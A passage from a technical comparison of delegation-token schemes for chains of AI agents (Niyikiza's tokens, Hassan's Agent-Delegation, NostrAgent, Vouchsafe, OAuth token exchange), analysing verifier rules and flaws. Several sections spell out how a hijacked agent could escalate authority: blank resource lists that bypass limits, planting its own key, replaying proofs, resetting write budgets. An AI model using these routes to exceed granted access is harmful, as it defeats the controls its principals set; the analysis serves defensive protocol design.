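This strictness matters most when a parent uses one_of and a child uses not_one_of. Suppose the parent allows only "staging" or "test", and the child allows anything except "test". The child then accepts "production", which the parent does not, even though it appears only to remove an option. As Tenuo notes in its comparison code, the verifier checks a request only against the leaf's constraints, so the parent's list would not block "production" later.

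### Why the verifier refuses some narrower tokens

Niyikiza lets others define new constraint types, such as one that keeps file paths inside a folder. Each new type must include a comparison that is decidable, sound and deterministic. A verifier that doesn't recognize a type must fail closed.

A decidable comparison always finishes, and Niyikiza also rules out comparisons that would take an impractical amount of computing. A sound comparison accepts a child only if the parent allows every value the child allows. A deterministic comparison gives the same answer in every correct implementation, so a chain can't pass at one service and fail at another that follows the same rules.

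Niyikiza's draft allows a comparison to refuse a child that is in fact narrower, but never to accept one that grants more than its parent. If people could write constraints as arbitrary programs, no algorithm could always tell whether one was at least as strict as another. Even with the simple types in the table, accepting every narrower child would take many more rules, and each rule could contain a mistake.

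Suppose a parent allows any(exact "pdf", exact "csv") and a child allows exact "pdf". The child is narrower, but the verifier refuses it because the draft has no rule for an exact child under an "any" parent. The agent can avoid this by writing the child as any(exact "pdf"), whose only clause matches one of the parent's.

The pairing rule for "all" also rejects some constraints that are narrower than the parent's. If the parent requires an amount to be at least 10 and at most 100 in two separate clauses, a child with the single clause "between 20 and 50" fails, because one child clause can't count for two parent clauses. A programmer who runs into such refusals may pass on the parent's constraint unchanged, so the next agent gets more authority than it needs.

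### Checking a token for one quarterly report

In the draft's own example, a root token lets an orchestrating agent, which divides a task among other agents, read two quarterly reports and search an index. The orchestrating agent then derives a child for a second agent that needs only one of the reports. With times counted from the moment the issuer signed the root, the tokens look like this:

| | Parent | Child |
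|---|---|---|
| Issued | 0 s | 120 s |
| Expires | 3,600 s | 1,920 s (1,800 s after issue) |
| Depth | 0, maximum 3 | 1, maximum 3 |
| read_file | one_of: Q3 report, Q4 report | exact: Q3 report |
| search_index | any arguments | not included |

At 300 seconds the second agent asks for the Q3 report. It sends both tokens and a proof of possession, which is a short signed message containing the time, a random identifier, the child's identifier, the name of the tool and the arguments. The verifier then works through eight steps:

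1. Confirm that the chain isn't empty.
2. Check the size of the tokens and look for repeated token identifiers. Niyikiza recommends limits of 64 KB for a token and 256 KB for a chain.
3. Check the root. Its signature passes under the issuer's stored public key, its depth is 0, it has no parent hash, and it has 3,300 seconds left.
4. Compare the child with the parent, using the first five rules. The child's signature passes under the key in the parent, its depth is 1, it expires before the parent, the Q3 report is on the parent's list, and the hash matches.
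5. Count the tokens. There are two, which is the leaf's depth plus one.
6. Compare the request with the leaf, which allows read_file for the Q3 report.
7. Check the proof of possession. Its signature passes under the key in the child, it names the same tool and arguments as the request, and its time is within 30 seconds of the verifier's clock.
8. Permit the request.

In a longer chain, the verifier repeats step 4 for each pair of adjacent tokens, taking each key from the previous token, as a browser does with certificates. Unlike an AgentPin verifier, it already has the first key, so it reads only the token identifiers before checking signatures. It must not rely on those identifiers until the signatures pass.

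Sending the whole chain can make a request's headers too large. One token is typically 1 to 4 KB, and many web servers refuse headers larger than 4 to 8 KB, so Niyikiza recommends putting the chain in the request body. Sending the whole chain also shows the verifier every constraint in it. If a customer's root token allows up to 1,000 euros and the booking agent's child token allows 500, the rental company can read both figures and learn that the customer was willing to pay more.

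### Changing one field at a time

Suppose an attacker hijacks the orchestrating agent and can use its private key to sign altered child tokens. If anyone else alters a child token, it fails the signature check in step 4b. The table shows the first check that each change fails, with letters for the separate checks within a step. Everything else is the same as in the draft's example.

| What changes | New value | Where it fails |
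|---|---|---|
| Child's expiry | 3,601 s | 4h: one second later than the parent's |
| Child's time of issue | 1 s before the parent's | 4j: earlier than the parent's |
| Child's depth | 2 | 4d: must be 1 |
| Child's maximum depth | 4 | 4g: the parent's is 3 |
| Child's tools | adds write_file | 4p1: not among the parent's tools |
| Constraint on the path | removed | 4p2: the parent constrains the path |
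| Allowed path | Q2 report | 4p4: not on the parent's list |
| Parent hash | hash of another token | 4q: doesn't match the parent |
| Requested file | Q4 report | 6b: the child allows only Q3 |
| Signer of the proof | orchestrating agent | 7b: not the child's key |
| Arguments in the proof | Q4 report, while the request is for Q3 | 7f: doesn't match the request |
| Arrival of the request | 31 s after the agent signed the proof | 7g: too old |

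The request for the Q4 report fails even though the parent token allows it, because the second agent can use only the permissions in the child token.

If the attacker puts their own public key in the child token's cnf field, every check passes. They can then sign proofs and read the Q3 report until the token expires. The rules limit how much authority an agent passes on, but the orchestrating agent decides who receives it.

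### What Tenuo has tested and proved

Tenuo's reference implementation, written mainly in Rust, can derive tokens and verify chains. The company says that an offline check takes less than 50 microseconds. By November 2026, the implementation had reached version 0.3.5 and Tenuo described its core as stable. It had also added support for signed revocation lists, which the draft does not define.

In a README published by May, Tenuo said it had formally verified the core narrowing rules. Niyikiza's June draft more cautiously describes the verification as still in progress. The verification covers only the fourth rule, which compares capabilities and constraints, and leaves out signatures, hash links and proof of possession. Niyikiza considers those parts well established and the fourth rule new.

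Tenuo used Alloy and Z3 to check its rules. Alloy searches every example up to a chosen size for one that breaks a rule, and it found none with up to 8 constraints and 8 values. This rules out violations within those limits. It is also good evidence for larger examples, though not proof, because mistakes in rules like these tend to show up in small ones. Z3 can prove a statement about all numbers at once. Tenuo's test code refers to Z3 proofs for two comparisons, an exact value under a range and a smaller block of internet addresses under a larger one.

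A proof about the rules doesn't guarantee that the program follows them, so Tenuo wrote tests to check the Rust code against the two models. One test generates random ranges and values, and confirms that the code accepts an exact value only if it lies within the parent's range. The test for address blocks confirms that the code accepts a smaller block, but doesn't check that it refuses a larger one.

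In another test, the code in the April version refused any(exact "req1") under any(exact "req1", exact "req2"), which the draft accepts. Tenuo's comparison function had no rule for an "any" child under an "any" parent, so it would have refused even an identical copy. The refusal is safe, but the workaround for the "pdf" example would have failed in the draft's own reference implementation. Two verifiers could also reach different results on the same chain, which the determinism requirement should prevent.

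The April code could also accept some very large numbers that were slightly over a range's maximum. It converted numbers to a 64-bit floating-point format, which can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³ (9,007,199,254,740,992). For example, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds down to 2⁵³, so the code would accept it even if the maximum were 2⁵³. Tenuo warns programmers about the lost precision, which is unlikely to matter for payments but could matter for long account or record numbers.

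### Repeated requests

An attacker who copies an entire request, not just the chain, also gets a valid proof of possession and can resend it with the request. The proof covers the arguments, so the attacker can't change the file or the amount, but a repeated payment still does harm.

The verifier can limit how long a copied proof works by checking its timestamp. With a tolerance of 30 seconds either way, Niyikiza estimates that the copy works for about 60 seconds and considers that acceptable only for harmless requests, such as reading the same report twice. For payments, deletions and anything else with side effects, the verifier must store each proof's identifier and refuse it the second time.

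The verifier can delete an identifier once the proof is too old to pass the time check, so a service that receives ten requests a second would need to store only about 600 identifiers. But all the servers that accept the same chain have to share that list, or an attacker can resend a proof to a server that hasn't recorded its identifier. Niyikiza leaves the design of the shared list to whoever runs the service. A verifier can check a payment's chain offline, but it needs the shared list before it can safely make the payment.

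A proof can also name the service it is for, but this field is optional. Niyikiza recommends requiring it wherever several services accept the same chain, because otherwise one service could reuse a fresh proof at another.

### The parent token still works

A parent token stays valid after a narrower child is made from it. On the day Niyikiza announced version 01 on the OAuth mailing list, Madden (2026) objected that macaroons handle this better, because the recipient of a narrowed macaroon can't recover the broader one. In Niyikiza's design, the last agent receives a complete copy of every parent token, and Madden asked what would stop it from sending the root token back to the orchestrating agent.

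Niyikiza (2026) replied that a copy of the parent token is useless without its holder's private key. The parent token stays valid on purpose, because an orchestrating agent often derives tokens for several other agents and still needs its own authority. Niyikiza accepted that the tokens lack the protection that macaroons get from replacing the hash, and that someone who steals a private key can do everything its token allows until the token expires or is revoked.

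The reply deals with the attack Madden described, as long as every agent has its own key. But an agent may want to reduce its own authority, for example before it reads a web page that could contain malicious instructions. With a macaroon, it can narrow the token and delete the broader version, but with Niyikiza's tokens it has to keep the parent, because the child is useless without it. If the agent uses the same key for both, an intruder who takes over the agent gets the parent's full authority. The agent can avoid this by creating a new key for the child and destroying the old key.

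In the example with the quarterly reports, an intruder who steals the orchestrating agent's key at 300 seconds can read both reports and search the index for another 3,300 seconds. The narrow child token does not limit this access. The draft defines no way to revoke the parent token, because Niyikiza gave up revoking individual tokens so that checks could run offline.

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), an Internet-Draft from September, proposes a similar token format. Like Niyikiza's draft, it is one person's proposal, and Asor hopes to merge the two formats. Asor treats the surviving parent token as a security problem and offers three mitigations to use together: short-lived tokens bound to their holders' keys, parent hashes, and status lists for revocation.

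Short lifetimes help most, because they limit what an intruder can do even with a stolen key. The parent hash helps little, because it stops people from moving a child token to another parent but doesn't stop the parent's holder, or a thief with the holder's key, from using the parent directly.

Status lists let an issuer revoke the parent early. If verifiers downloaded a new list every five minutes, as AgentPin's do, the intruder in the example would lose access within five minutes of the revocation. But Asor's verifier checks the status of every token in the chain and refuses the request if any is revoked, so an issuer can't revoke the broad parent without also disabling all its children, including the narrow one.

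The two drafts also give the field del_max_depth different meanings. When it is set to 3, Niyikiza's rule allows depths 0 to 3, or four tokens, while Asor's allows only three. A chain of four tokens could therefore pass one verifier and fail the other.

Asor's eight verification steps have a more serious gap, because they require the verifier to check every signature but specify the key only for the root. Niyikiza's first rule requires each child token's signature to verify against the key in its parent. If a programmer following Asor's steps took the key from the child instead, anyone with a copy of a parent token could forge a child token. They could include the correct parent hash, since computing a hash requires no secret.

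## What a missing constraint means: three delegation designs compared

An agent can loosen a limit by leaving it out of the next link in the delegation chain. Suppose a company lets a reporting agent read only the sales reports. The reporting agent delegates to a charting agent and leaves out the file limit. The charting agent delegates to an archive agent and lists the payroll files as allowed. The archive agent then asks a file service for the payroll.

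The file service has to decide what the blank in the middle link means. If it means "all files", the reporting agent has passed on more access than it had. If it means "no files", the charting agent had no access to pass on. If it means that the reporting agent added no limit of its own, the company's limit should still apply. Any of these readings keeps the payroll files safe if the service applies it consistently.

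### Refusing the chain

Hassan's Agent-Delegation draft requires the verifier to refuse the whole chain if any link drops a limit that its parent set. Each link contains a set of capabilities (which the draft calls "scope"), a set of conditions ("floor") and an expiry time. The verifier compares each link's capabilities and conditions with its parent's, as in the car rental, and also checks that the link expires no later than its parent.

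Omitting a capability reduces authority, so a link with no capabilities is valid and grants nothing. Hassan treats a missing condition as a violation because omitting one increases authority.

Capability names must match byte for byte. The verifier may not use wildcards or prefixes, ignore case or trim spaces, so "booking" does not cover "booking:read", and "Booking:read" is a different capability from "booking:read". Even names that look identical can fail to match, because Unicode has more than one way to store an accented letter. Hassan requires exact matching because two verifiers with different matching rules could reach different results for the same chain. Whoever writes the grants must therefore list every capability in full.

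For conditions, Hassan allows four kinds of comparison:

| Comparison | What the child's value must be | Example of a stricter child |
|---|---|---|
| min | at least the parent's | minimum credential age goes from 90 to 180 days |
| max | at most the parent's | number of permitted writes goes from 10 to 4 |
| rank | no higher than the parent's on an ordered list | permitted actions go from writing to reading only |
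| one_of | a non-empty subset of the parent's | permitted regions go from {EU, UK} to {EU} |

The regions example is invented, because each one_of condition Hassan has defined so far holds a single value, which the child must repeat. Ages and other durations must be in days or years. The verifier rejects months because their length varies, so it could not determine whether "one month" is stricter than "30 days".

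In all four comparisons, a child must include every condition that its parent has. A programmer could easily write software that goes through the child's conditions and compares each with the parent's, but this misses any that the child lacks. The software has to go through the parent's conditions instead. One of Hassan's test chains tests for this mistake. The parent requires a credential at least 180 days old and the child has no age condition, so a correct verifier refuses the chain.

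The verifier must also refuse a link that contains a condition name it doesn't recognize. Suppose somebody misspells credentialAgeMin in the root link. If the verifier ignored unknown names, as ordinary JSON Web Token software does, the age requirement would disappear without anyone noticing. However, a verifier with an old list of names will refuse every chain that uses a newer name.

Hassan has not defined a condition for files, but someone could register one that uses the one_of comparison. The file service would then refuse the chain at the blank link, before it checked the link that lists the payroll files. It would also refuse the chain if the charting agent had listed only the sales reports, although that chain does no harm. The reporting agent would have to issue a new link that repeats the company's limit.

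The only known implementation is Hassan's own proof of concept, which nobody outside the project has reviewed. Hassan worked out the expected results of the test chains by hand and had not run the chains against any software.

### Checking each link only against its parent

*NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a research prototype from the University of Southern Denmark. The prototype uses Nostr, a protocol in which people sign short messages and post them to relay servers, which store and forward them. Each delegation is one of these messages and lists the agent's capabilities, the resources it may use them on and the actions it may take.

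The verifier makes seven checks at each link. The link's capabilities, resources and actions must each be a subset of its parent's. The link must expire no later than its parent, and the recipient of one grant must be the author of the next. The chain must not exceed its maximum depth or loop back on itself.

The list of capabilities can never be empty, but an empty list of resources or actions means "unrestricted". Larsen and Moghaddam chose this default for convenience, because the person who creates the root link usually knows which capabilities to grant but not every resource they might apply to. If the format required a full list, they argue, people would write wildcards with the same effect.

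The difficulty comes when an empty list appears in the middle of a chain. To compare the blank link with the company's link, the verifier checks whether the empty set is a subset of {sales reports}. It is, because the empty set is a subset of every set. To compare the payroll link with the blank link, the verifier treats the blank as unrestricted, so the payroll files are allowed. The same empty list counts as nothing in one comparison and as everything in the next:

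| How the verifier reads an empty list | Blank link under the sales link | Payroll link under the blank link |
|---|---|---|
| always as "everything" | refuse | pass |
| always as "nothing" | pass | refuse |
| as "nothing" in a child and "everything" in a parent | pass | pass |

With either consistent reading, one of the two comparisons fails, so the chain doesn't grant access to the payroll files. With the mixed reading, both comparisons pass, even though {payroll files} is not a subset of {sales reports}.

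In mathematical terms, the mixed comparison is not transitive. Write C ≼ P if the verifier accepts resource list C under parent list P. Then:

- {payroll files} ≼ ∅
- ∅ ≼ {sales reports}
- but not {payroll files} ≼ {sales reports}

The verifier in the car rental could check the chain one link at a time because its comparisons were transitive. Asor's design relies on the same property. Comparisons between NostrAgent's resource lists are not transitive, so adding more pairwise checks of the same kind would not help.

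An attacker doesn't need the payroll link either. The blank link doesn't restrict the charting agent's resources, so the charting agent could request the payroll files itself. The reporting agent could also create a second key pair and issue a blank link to its own new key. So if the chain may grow by one link, the reporting agent can bypass the company's limit on files.

Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that an unrestricted link in the middle of a chain loses the earlier limits on resources and actions, and they advise users who need those limits to restrict every link. This advice helps honest agents that might otherwise forget. A hijacked agent can leave the list empty on purpose, so the verifier needs to enforce the rule. It could refuse any empty list under a parent whose list is not empty. Their tests confirm that the prototype refuses a link that adds resources to a restricted parent's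 list, but the problem arises when a link leaves the list empty.

Capabilities don't have this problem because they can't be blank. In the example, an archive agent whose only capability is reading could read the payroll files but not change them.

### Combining every limit on the path

*Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) takes the third approach, in which leaving a constraint blank neither adds nor removes a limit. Kuri, who works at Ionzero, designed it for places without a reliable network, such as disaster zones. Its basic token is an attestation, a statement signed by one party, such as a request to upload a file. A second party can sign a vouch, which endorses a particular token for certain capabilities. Someone else can then vouch for that vouch.

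The verifier has a list of parties it trusts, each with a maximum set of capabilities. To decide on a request, it looks for a path of vouches that leads from a trusted party to the attestation, and computes what is left after applying every limit on the path:

scope(p) = s_r ∩ scope(v₁) ∩ … ∩ scope(vₖ) ∩ scope(t)

Here s_r is the trusted party's maximum, v₁ to vₖ are the vouches, and t is the attestation. The verifier accepts a request only if scope(p) includes every capability the request requires.

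If the attestation has no limit of its own, the verifier treats its scope as S, the set of all capabilities. Because X ∩ S = X for any set X, the missing limit has no effect on the result. Kuri applies this rule only to the attestation and requires every vouch to state its scope, so a strict implementation would not allow the blank link. The same rule would still work there. Vouchsafe has no separate list of files, so the example needs capabilities such as read:sales and read:payroll. If the verifier trusts the company for both, the calculation is:

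{read:sales, read:payroll} ∩ {read:sales} ∩ S ∩ {read:payroll} = ∅

The intersection is empty, so the file service refuses the request. No later link could restore access to the payroll files, because an intersection contains only what is in both sets. If the charting agent had listed both kinds of file, {read:sales} would remain, and the archive agent could read the sales reports but not the payroll files.

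The verifier also never combines capabilities from different paths. If one path allows an agent to create bookings and another allows it to make payments, a request that needs both capabilities fails because no single path allows both.

The three designs would treat variations on the example as follows, assuming a registered file condition for Agent-Delegation and the extended rule for blank links in Vouchsafe:

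| Files listed in the three links | Agent-Delegation | NostrAgent | Vouchsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| sales; blank; payroll | refuse | allow payroll | refuse |
| sales; blank; sales | refuse | allow sales | allow sales |
| sales; sales; sales and payroll | refuse | refuse | allow sales |

Hassan's approach exposes mistakes and attacks, because a link that claims too much makes the whole request fail. With Vouchsafe, the request for sales reports goes through, and an agent's additional claim to payroll access might go unnoticed. A verifier could get the benefit of both by computing the intersection and recording any link that exceeds it. NostrAgent's verifier could also keep a running intersection. Its prototype checks a four-link chain in about 0.06 milliseconds, so it has plenty of time for one more comparison at each link.

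Vouchsafe uses a different signing order from the other two designs. A vouch contains the hash of the token it endorses, so that token must already exist. The archive agent would write its request first, and the company would sign last. This suits a person who wants to approve a particular upload, but it's awkward for a company that wants to authorize a task in the morning and let its agents divide up the work during the day.

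### What Vouchsafe leaves to the application

Kuri's model has no numerical limits or expiry times. An application can discard expired tokens before it starts the calculation, but it has to enforce limits on amounts itself. The README for the Vouchsafe JavaScript library gives an example in which Alice lets Bob upload one file of up to 5 MB within five minutes. Her vouch contains `maxUses: 1` and a maximum size. The sample code for the storage service checks the path of vouches and prints the file's name but never reads either limit, though the README mentions that the application can enforce them. If a programmer copied the code unchanged, Bob could reuse the tokens until they expired, and the service would not check his files against Alice's size limit.

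A verifier can also omit a constraint. If the programmer doesn't specify which capabilities a request needs, the library accepts any path on which at least one capability survives. An agent with permission to read sales reports would then pass the check when it asked for the payroll. The library returns the list of surviving capabilities, so the application can still catch the mistake if it checks the list.

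Extending the calculation to numbers would be fairly simple. For a maximum, the verifier would keep the lowest value on the path, and for a minimum, it would keep the highest. A missing value would leave the current one unchanged. Kuri leaves richer limits to future research.

Missing tokens need different treatment from missing limits. An agent that withholds a vouch only breaks its own delegation path, but if it withholds a revocation, which in Vouchsafe is another signed token, the verifier may accept withdrawn authority. The agent has no reason to send the revocation, so the verifier needs to get it from elsewhere.

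### Limits on what several agents do together

Some limits can fail even when every link repeats them correctly. Suppose a person gives a travel assistant a budget of 10 writes on a travel site. The assistant gives a car agent and a hotel agent one link each, both with a budget of 10. Both links pass, because 10 ≤ 10. But if each agent makes 10 writes, together they make 20. The site can't detect this by comparing links, because neither agent's chain contains the other agent's link, and none of the links record what the agents have already done.

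Hassan therefore separates the limit, which is in the links, from the count, which the verifier keeps. The count covers every write under the same root link. To find the right count, the verifier computes an identifier for the chain:

chain identifier = SHA-256(signature of the root link)

The car agent's chain and the hotel agent's chain start with the same root link, so they have the same identifier and share one count. Delegating to a third agent doesn't start a new count, because the root link stays the same. After 10 bookings by any combination of these agents, the site refuses the next one.

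The verifier must compute the identifier itself. In one of Hassan's test cases, the budget is 2, so the verifier admits two requests and refuses the third. The agent then sends a fourth request with an identifier of its own choosing. A verifier that relied on this identifier would find no record of it, start a new count and let the request through. The verifier must also check and update the count in a single step. Otherwise, it could admit two requests that arrive together when only one write remains.

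Hassan doesn't specify a signature scheme for the links, and with some schemes, including ES256, which AgentPin uses, an agent could still get a new budget. Anyone with a valid ES256 signature can calculate a second valid signature for the same content without the private key. If the assistant replaced the root link's signature with this second version and signed new links below it, the chain would pass the signature checks but have a different identifier. To prevent this, a verifier could accept only one of the two forms.

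Reads don't use up the budget. By default, the verifier classifies each request by its HTTP method, which tells a web server what kind of request it is. GET counts as a read, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE count as writes. This is only approximate. Hassan surveyed 292 operations in CAMARA, a catalogue of telecom interfaces, and found that 57 of the 138 POST operations had names that suggested reading, such as "retrieve" or "check". An agent could use up its whole budget on these without changing anything. A service can correct the classification by publishing a signed list of its operations, if the chain allows the verifier to use the list.

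A single count also causes trouble when the links have different limits. Suppose the assistant gives the car agent a budget of 4 and the hotel agent a budget of 10, both from the person's original 10. If the site compares the total so far with the limit in the requesting agent's link, six hotel bookings will lock out the car agent before it has booked anything, because 6 is more than 4. If the site instead counts down from the person's 10, the car agent can make 10 bookings and its own limit has no effect. Hassan's text could be read either way, since it first defines the count as the number of writes spent and then has the verifier reduce the number remaining. To enforce both limits, the site would need a separate count for each link that sets one, and would admit a write only if every link in the chain had budget left.

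Even here, the verifier has to interpret missing limits. If no link in the chain includes a write budget, the limit is the issuer's published default, or zero if there is none. That is safe, but neither link in Hassan's own car rental example includes a write budget. Under the draft's rules, the rental service would have to refuse the booking the example is meant to allow, unless the issuer had published a higher default.

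The assistant might try to fix this by adding a budget of 10 to the booking agent's link. Hassan's "max" rule compares a child's value with its parent's, and here the parent has none. A verifier that followed only that rule would accept the link, raising the budget from 0 to 10 without the person's consent. For durations, Hassan tells verifiers to compare a link with the issuer's published value as well as the parent's, but the rules for write budgets don't include this step. A verifier can prevent the increase by filling in the default values before it compares the links.

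Each verifier keeps its own count, so if the assistant's agents deal directly with a car rental company, a hotel chain and an airline, a budget of 10 allows up to 30 writes in total. Hassan's draft doesn't include a way to share a count between companies. The companies could set up a shared count themselves but, as with Niyikiza's shared list of used proofs, they could then no longer accept a booking offline.

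## OAuth token exchange: chains vouched for by an authorization server

Companies that need a shared server anyway could let it check the delegations too. The rental service would then rely on that server's record of who delegated to whom, and check one signature instead of a chain. Many companies already run a server for OAuth that could do this.

When Alice connects a calendar app to her email account, the email provider's authorization server asks for her approval and gives the app an access token, so the app never needs her password. The app sends the token with each request to the service that holds her data, which OAuth calls the resource server. The token has an expiry time and a scope, which is a list of permission names. The resource server either checks the authorization server's signature on the token or queries that server about the token, which is called introspection. In the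 terms used so far, the authorization server is the issuer, the resource server is the verifier and the scope is a set of capabilities.

### How token exchange works

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, specified how a program can trade one token for another. The IETF published the document in January 2020, so this part of the design is an established standard. In the car rental, an exchange could go like this:

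1. The assistant has an access token that names Alice as the subject and the assistant as the actor. It sends this token to the booking agent along with the job.
2. The booking agent sends two tokens to the authorization server. The subject token, which it has just received, shows on whose behalf it wants to act. The actor token identifies the booking agent itself.
3. The server validates both tokens and decides, under its own policy, whether to allow the delegation.
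4. If it does, it issues a new token for use at the rental service.

The body of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example",
  "aud": "https://rental.example",
  "exp": 1793530800,
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "booking:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" field names the current actor, and each nested one names an earlier actor. When the rental service decides whether to allow the booking, it may use only the top-level fields and the current actor. Jones and colleagues treat nested entries as informational, so the rental service can log the assistant's entry, but it would break the standard if it refused bookings because they had passed through a particular assistant.

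The actor token is optional. Without one, the new token names only Alice, so the rental service can't tell that an agent is involved. The standard calls this impersonation.

The new token depends only loosely on the old one. In the standard's own delegation example, the subject token has 50 seconds left when the server issues a new token that lasts an hour. That token would fail Niyikiza's lifetime rule, because the agent gains 59 minutes by passing on its authority. Revoking the old token doesn't automatically revoke the new one, and the standard lets the server decide whether to narrow the scope.

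### Two valid tokens from different delegations

The server must validate the subject token and the actor token, but the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same delegation. Suppose Alice has authorized the assistant and Bob has authorized a parcel agent, and the server receives Alice's token as the subject token and the parcel agent's as the actor token. Both tokens are genuine and current, so a server that checks nothing else could issue a correctly signed token in which the parcel agent acts for Alice, even though she has never dealt with it.

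*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) calls this delegation chain splicing, the name used when it was reported to the OAuth mailing list in February 2026. It resembles the grant-context substitution that Niyikiza's hash link prevents. The rental service can't detect it, because the signature, audience and expiry are all correct.

The false record could mislead anyone who investigates a booking later. It could also affect the booking itself, because it lists the parcel agent as the current actor, and the rental service is allowed to use the current actor in its decision. If the service accepts bookings only from approved agents, a false actor could get a request past that rule.

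The missing check can be as simple as comparing two names:

subject_token.aud = actor_token.sub

Alice's token would have to name the agent it is meant for as its audience, and the actor token would have to belong to that agent. The standard also has an optional field, may_act, that names who has permission to act for the subject, in this case Alice. Chiradeep (2026), who reported the problem, recommends using both checks.

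Comparing the names can be complicated. A large company may run many copies of an agent, so a token for "agent-x-service" might arrive with an actor token for "agent-x-instance-47". The audience field may also be missing or list several agents. An agent could also request a token addressed to any agent, so the server has to check that Alice allowed this further delegation before issuing the token.

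Names also can't distinguish two jobs done by the same agent, so Sweeney's proposed fix uses token identifiers as well. At each delegation, the server signs a receipt listing the identifiers of the parent and child tokens, the identities of both agents and the capabilities passed on. A verifier can follow the receipts back to the user's original consent.

The child token contains only the receipts' identifiers, and Sweeney doesn't define how an outside verifier would get the receipts. The server that issues the token also signs the receipt, so if it accepted mismatched tokens, it could also sign a false receipt. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, an April 2026 draft, proposes linked receipts that let a recipient check earlier steps without relying only on the issuer of the current token.

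Some people doubt that the standard needs to change. Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services argued on the mailing list that each server should decide which exchanges to accept, based on its own risks. Agents choose their path as they work, so a server often can't know in advance which other agents will need a token. Lombardo wanted more security guidance and thought any mandatory chain belonged in a separate document, partly because a chain reveals past interactions.

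Chiradeep agreed that the more complex cases depend on the deployment, but replied that people can't weigh a risk they have never heard of. Chiradeep knew of no mainstream authorization server that validated the integrity of delegation chains. Chiradeep also accepted that the real-world example offered earlier, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's Entra ID, was a weak comparison because it was caused by unsigned tokens and a missing check on which organisation's data the caller could reach. The argument for a fix therefore rests mainly on what the standard permits.

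### Recording each delegation

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a signed history to the token, in a new field called `delegation_chain` that lists the delegations from newest to oldest. Its authors work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, but it is still an individual Internet-Draft.

The delegating agent asks the server for the next agent's token and names the recipient, so there is no separate actor token to mismatch. However, the draft's list of server checks doesn't include confirming that the requesting agent is the one named in the subject token. The draft does recommend binding tokens to their holders' keys, which would help.

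In its full example, a user lets a shopping assistant (Agent A) manage a cart. Agent A delegates to Agent B, which asks Agent C to check the stock of item 123. Agent C's token contains two records:

| | Record 0 (newest) | Record 1 (oldest) |
|---|---|---|
| Delegator | Agent B | Agent A |
| Recipient | Agent C | Agent B |
| Time | 15 minutes after record 1 | start of the chain |
| Allowed actions | inventory_check, for item 123 | cart_op or inventory_op |
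| Signed by | Agent B and the server | Agent A and the server |

**The root authorization.** The user's grant to Agent A is the token that Agent A received at the start. It is not one of these records, and the shop's resource server never sees it. The shop could use introspection to confirm that the token is still valid, but this normally requires a copy of it. The shop will therefore often have to rely on the authorization server, which checked the token when it issued the next one. A record can also refer to evidence of the user's consent.

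The authorization server must sign every record. The delegating agent should sign too, so that a compromised server can't fabricate a delegation, but this second signature is optional. The draft doesn't define a field for sending it to the server, so each deployment would have to define its own.

Neither signature covers the user's identity. If the records don't reference the user's consent, Agent A's signature on a delegation to Agent B would look equally valid in Alice's chain and in Bob's. The server's signature on the whole token stops an agent from moving a record from one chain to the other, but a compromised server could still do it. Including a unique consent reference in every record would prevent this, because both signatures cover that field.

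**Continuity.** With the newest record first, the correct rule for matching each recipient to the next delegator is:

record[i].delegatee_id = record[i−1].delegator_id

In the example, Agent A delegates to Agent B in record 1, and Agent B delegates to Agent C in record 0, so the chain is continuous. But the draft reverses the two fields in its formula, requiring record[i].delegator_id to equal record[i−1].delegatee_id. This compares Agent A with Agent C, so a verifier that followed the formula would reject the draft's example. The formula would be correct if the oldest record came first.

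Liu and colleagues require the resource server to check that no delegation expanded the scope, but they make the scope field in each record optional. If the records omit it, the shop sees only the final scope and has nothing to compare it with. Even complete records don't include the scope that the user gave Agent A, so the shop has to rely on the authorization server to compare that scope with the first one recorded.

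The draft also describes a scope-only version of the example, which narrows "inventory:read" to "inventory:read:item:123". A server that matches scope names exactly, as in Hassan's draft, would refuse that step, so the servers need an agreed rule for which scope names include others.

The detailed policies in the table have a similar problem. Record 0, the later policy, allows inventory_check, while record 1 allows only cart_op and inventory_op. Unless the software treats inventory_check as a kind of inventory_op, record 0 allows something that record 1 does not. According to the example's audit notes, the user agreed to "manage cart", which was then interpreted to include inventory operations. When policies are too complex to compare, the draft lets the resource server rely on the authorization server's signature as evidence that the comparison took place.

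Each record adds about 500 to 1,000 bytes to the token. At the recommended limit of five delegations, the chain would take up 2.5 to 5 KB, enough to cause the same trouble with header limits as Niyikiza's chains. The token could contain a link to the chain instead, but then the resource server would have to fetch it.

### OIDC-A's seven rules

Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposed a delegation chain nine months earlier. OpenID Connect is a widely used sign-in system built on OAuth. Despite the version number, OIDC-A is one person's proposal. Its chain runs from oldest to newest, and its seven validation rules compare with the later draft as follows:

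| OIDC-A rule | Liu and colleagues' version |
|---|---|
| 1. The steps are in order of time | same check, newest first |
| 2. The verifier trusts the issuer of each step | the verifier must trust the server that signed each record |
| 3. The recipient of one step is the delegator of the next | same aim, but with the fields reversed |
| 4. Each step's scope is a subset of the delegator's | required, but records may omit the scope |
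| 5. The verifier enforces any constraints | recommended comparison of detailed policies |
| 6. The verifier checks signatures if the steps have them | the server must sign every record |
| 7. The chain meets local policy, such as a maximum length | recommended maximum of five delegations |

OIDC-A requires a scope in every step, so a verifier can compare one step with the next. But it doesn't require the steps to be signed individually, and it defines no field for such signatures. Liu and colleagues require signatures but leave the scope optional. A verifier needs both signatures and scopes to check independently that each delegation was genuine and narrower than the last.

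A chain could combine Alice's grant to the assistant with a grant the assistant made to a hotel agent on Bob's behalf. The assistant is named as the recipient of the first grant and the issuer of the second, so the chain passes rule 3. If the times and scopes also fit, an unsigned chain can pass all seven rules. Chiradeep's write-up, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, lists OIDC-A among the affected specifications. Signing each step wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because both grants could be genuine. Each step would also have to identify its parent, as Niyikiza's hash link does.

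OIDC-A's rules also don't compare the last recipient in the chain with the agent presenting the token. Liu and colleagues require that check.

### What a central server makes easier

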